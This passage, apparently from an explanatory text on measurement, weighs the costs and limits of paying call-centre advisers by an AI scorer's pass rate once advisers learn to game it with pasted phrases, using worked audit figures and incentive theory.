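| Following team trends | The scorer's errors stay the same over time and between teams | Fresh audit samples from each team, an archive and repeat calls |
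| Releasing a chatbot | A higher score means better answers to new requests | Hidden cases, an impossible case, fixed checks, a second scorer and a human reader with a veto |
| Paying individuals | Each adviser's own rate is right, even after advisers have tried to raise it | All the checks for team trends, comparable work, appeals and many audited conversations per adviser |

The gamed scorer can still find faults. Of the 2,330 conversations it now fails, 1,710 (73%) are bad, compared with 38% of conversations picked at random. A supervisor looking for coaching material saves a lot of time by reviewing the failed conversations. But she can't assume that a pass means a good conversation, because the scorer passes more than half of the bad ones.

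Individual pay is at the other extreme. If the manager wants to know an adviser's true monthly pass rate to within five points, and that rate is about 60%, the supervisor would have to grade 130 of the adviser's 200 conversations. For all 50 advisers, that is 6,500 conversations and 1,625 hours, about two-thirds of the work of grading everything by hand. Grading fewer conversations and averaging over several months would help, but by then the advisers may have found new phrases. The manager could instead pay a team bonus, for which 200 audited conversations per team might be enough, although hard-working advisers may resent sharing it.

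### Work that nobody should score for reward

Some people would conclude that the manager shouldn't tie pay to the score at all. Her bonus produced 200 more good conversations a month, but verifying each individual rate would take a supervisor about eight hours. The call-centre studies described earlier found real improvements from AI feedback when no pay depended on it, so coaching might have achieved as much without giving anyone a reason to paste phrases.

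The objection is stronger when the rubric omits the most important part of the work. An adviser who spends 40 minutes helping a recently widowed customer close her husband's account may do little that a scorer can credit, and one who correctly refuses a refund may fail because the customer leaves angry. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for a fixed wage applies here, because rewarding the measurable part of the job draws effort away from the rest.

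One reasonable objection is that the centre will still have to decide whom to promote, and the supervisors' impressions that replace the score also have serious faults, as the evidence on staff ratings showed. Advisers can flatter a supervisor too. Some gaming, such as pasting a phrase, is fairly harmless to customers, and service in the example did improve slightly. Wahi, who documented many failures, still regards AI scorers as the only way to judge meaning on a large scale, and objects only to giving them the final say.

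If advisers only paste phrases, audits can correct the manager's false impression. But if they split chats or pass difficult customers to colleagues, they make the service worse, and a more accurate estimate of the pass rate won't fix that. If the manager then goes back to paying a fixed wage, she may lose the two points of improvement, but once advisers drop the phrases, the scorer should again catch 70% of bad conversations instead of 45%.
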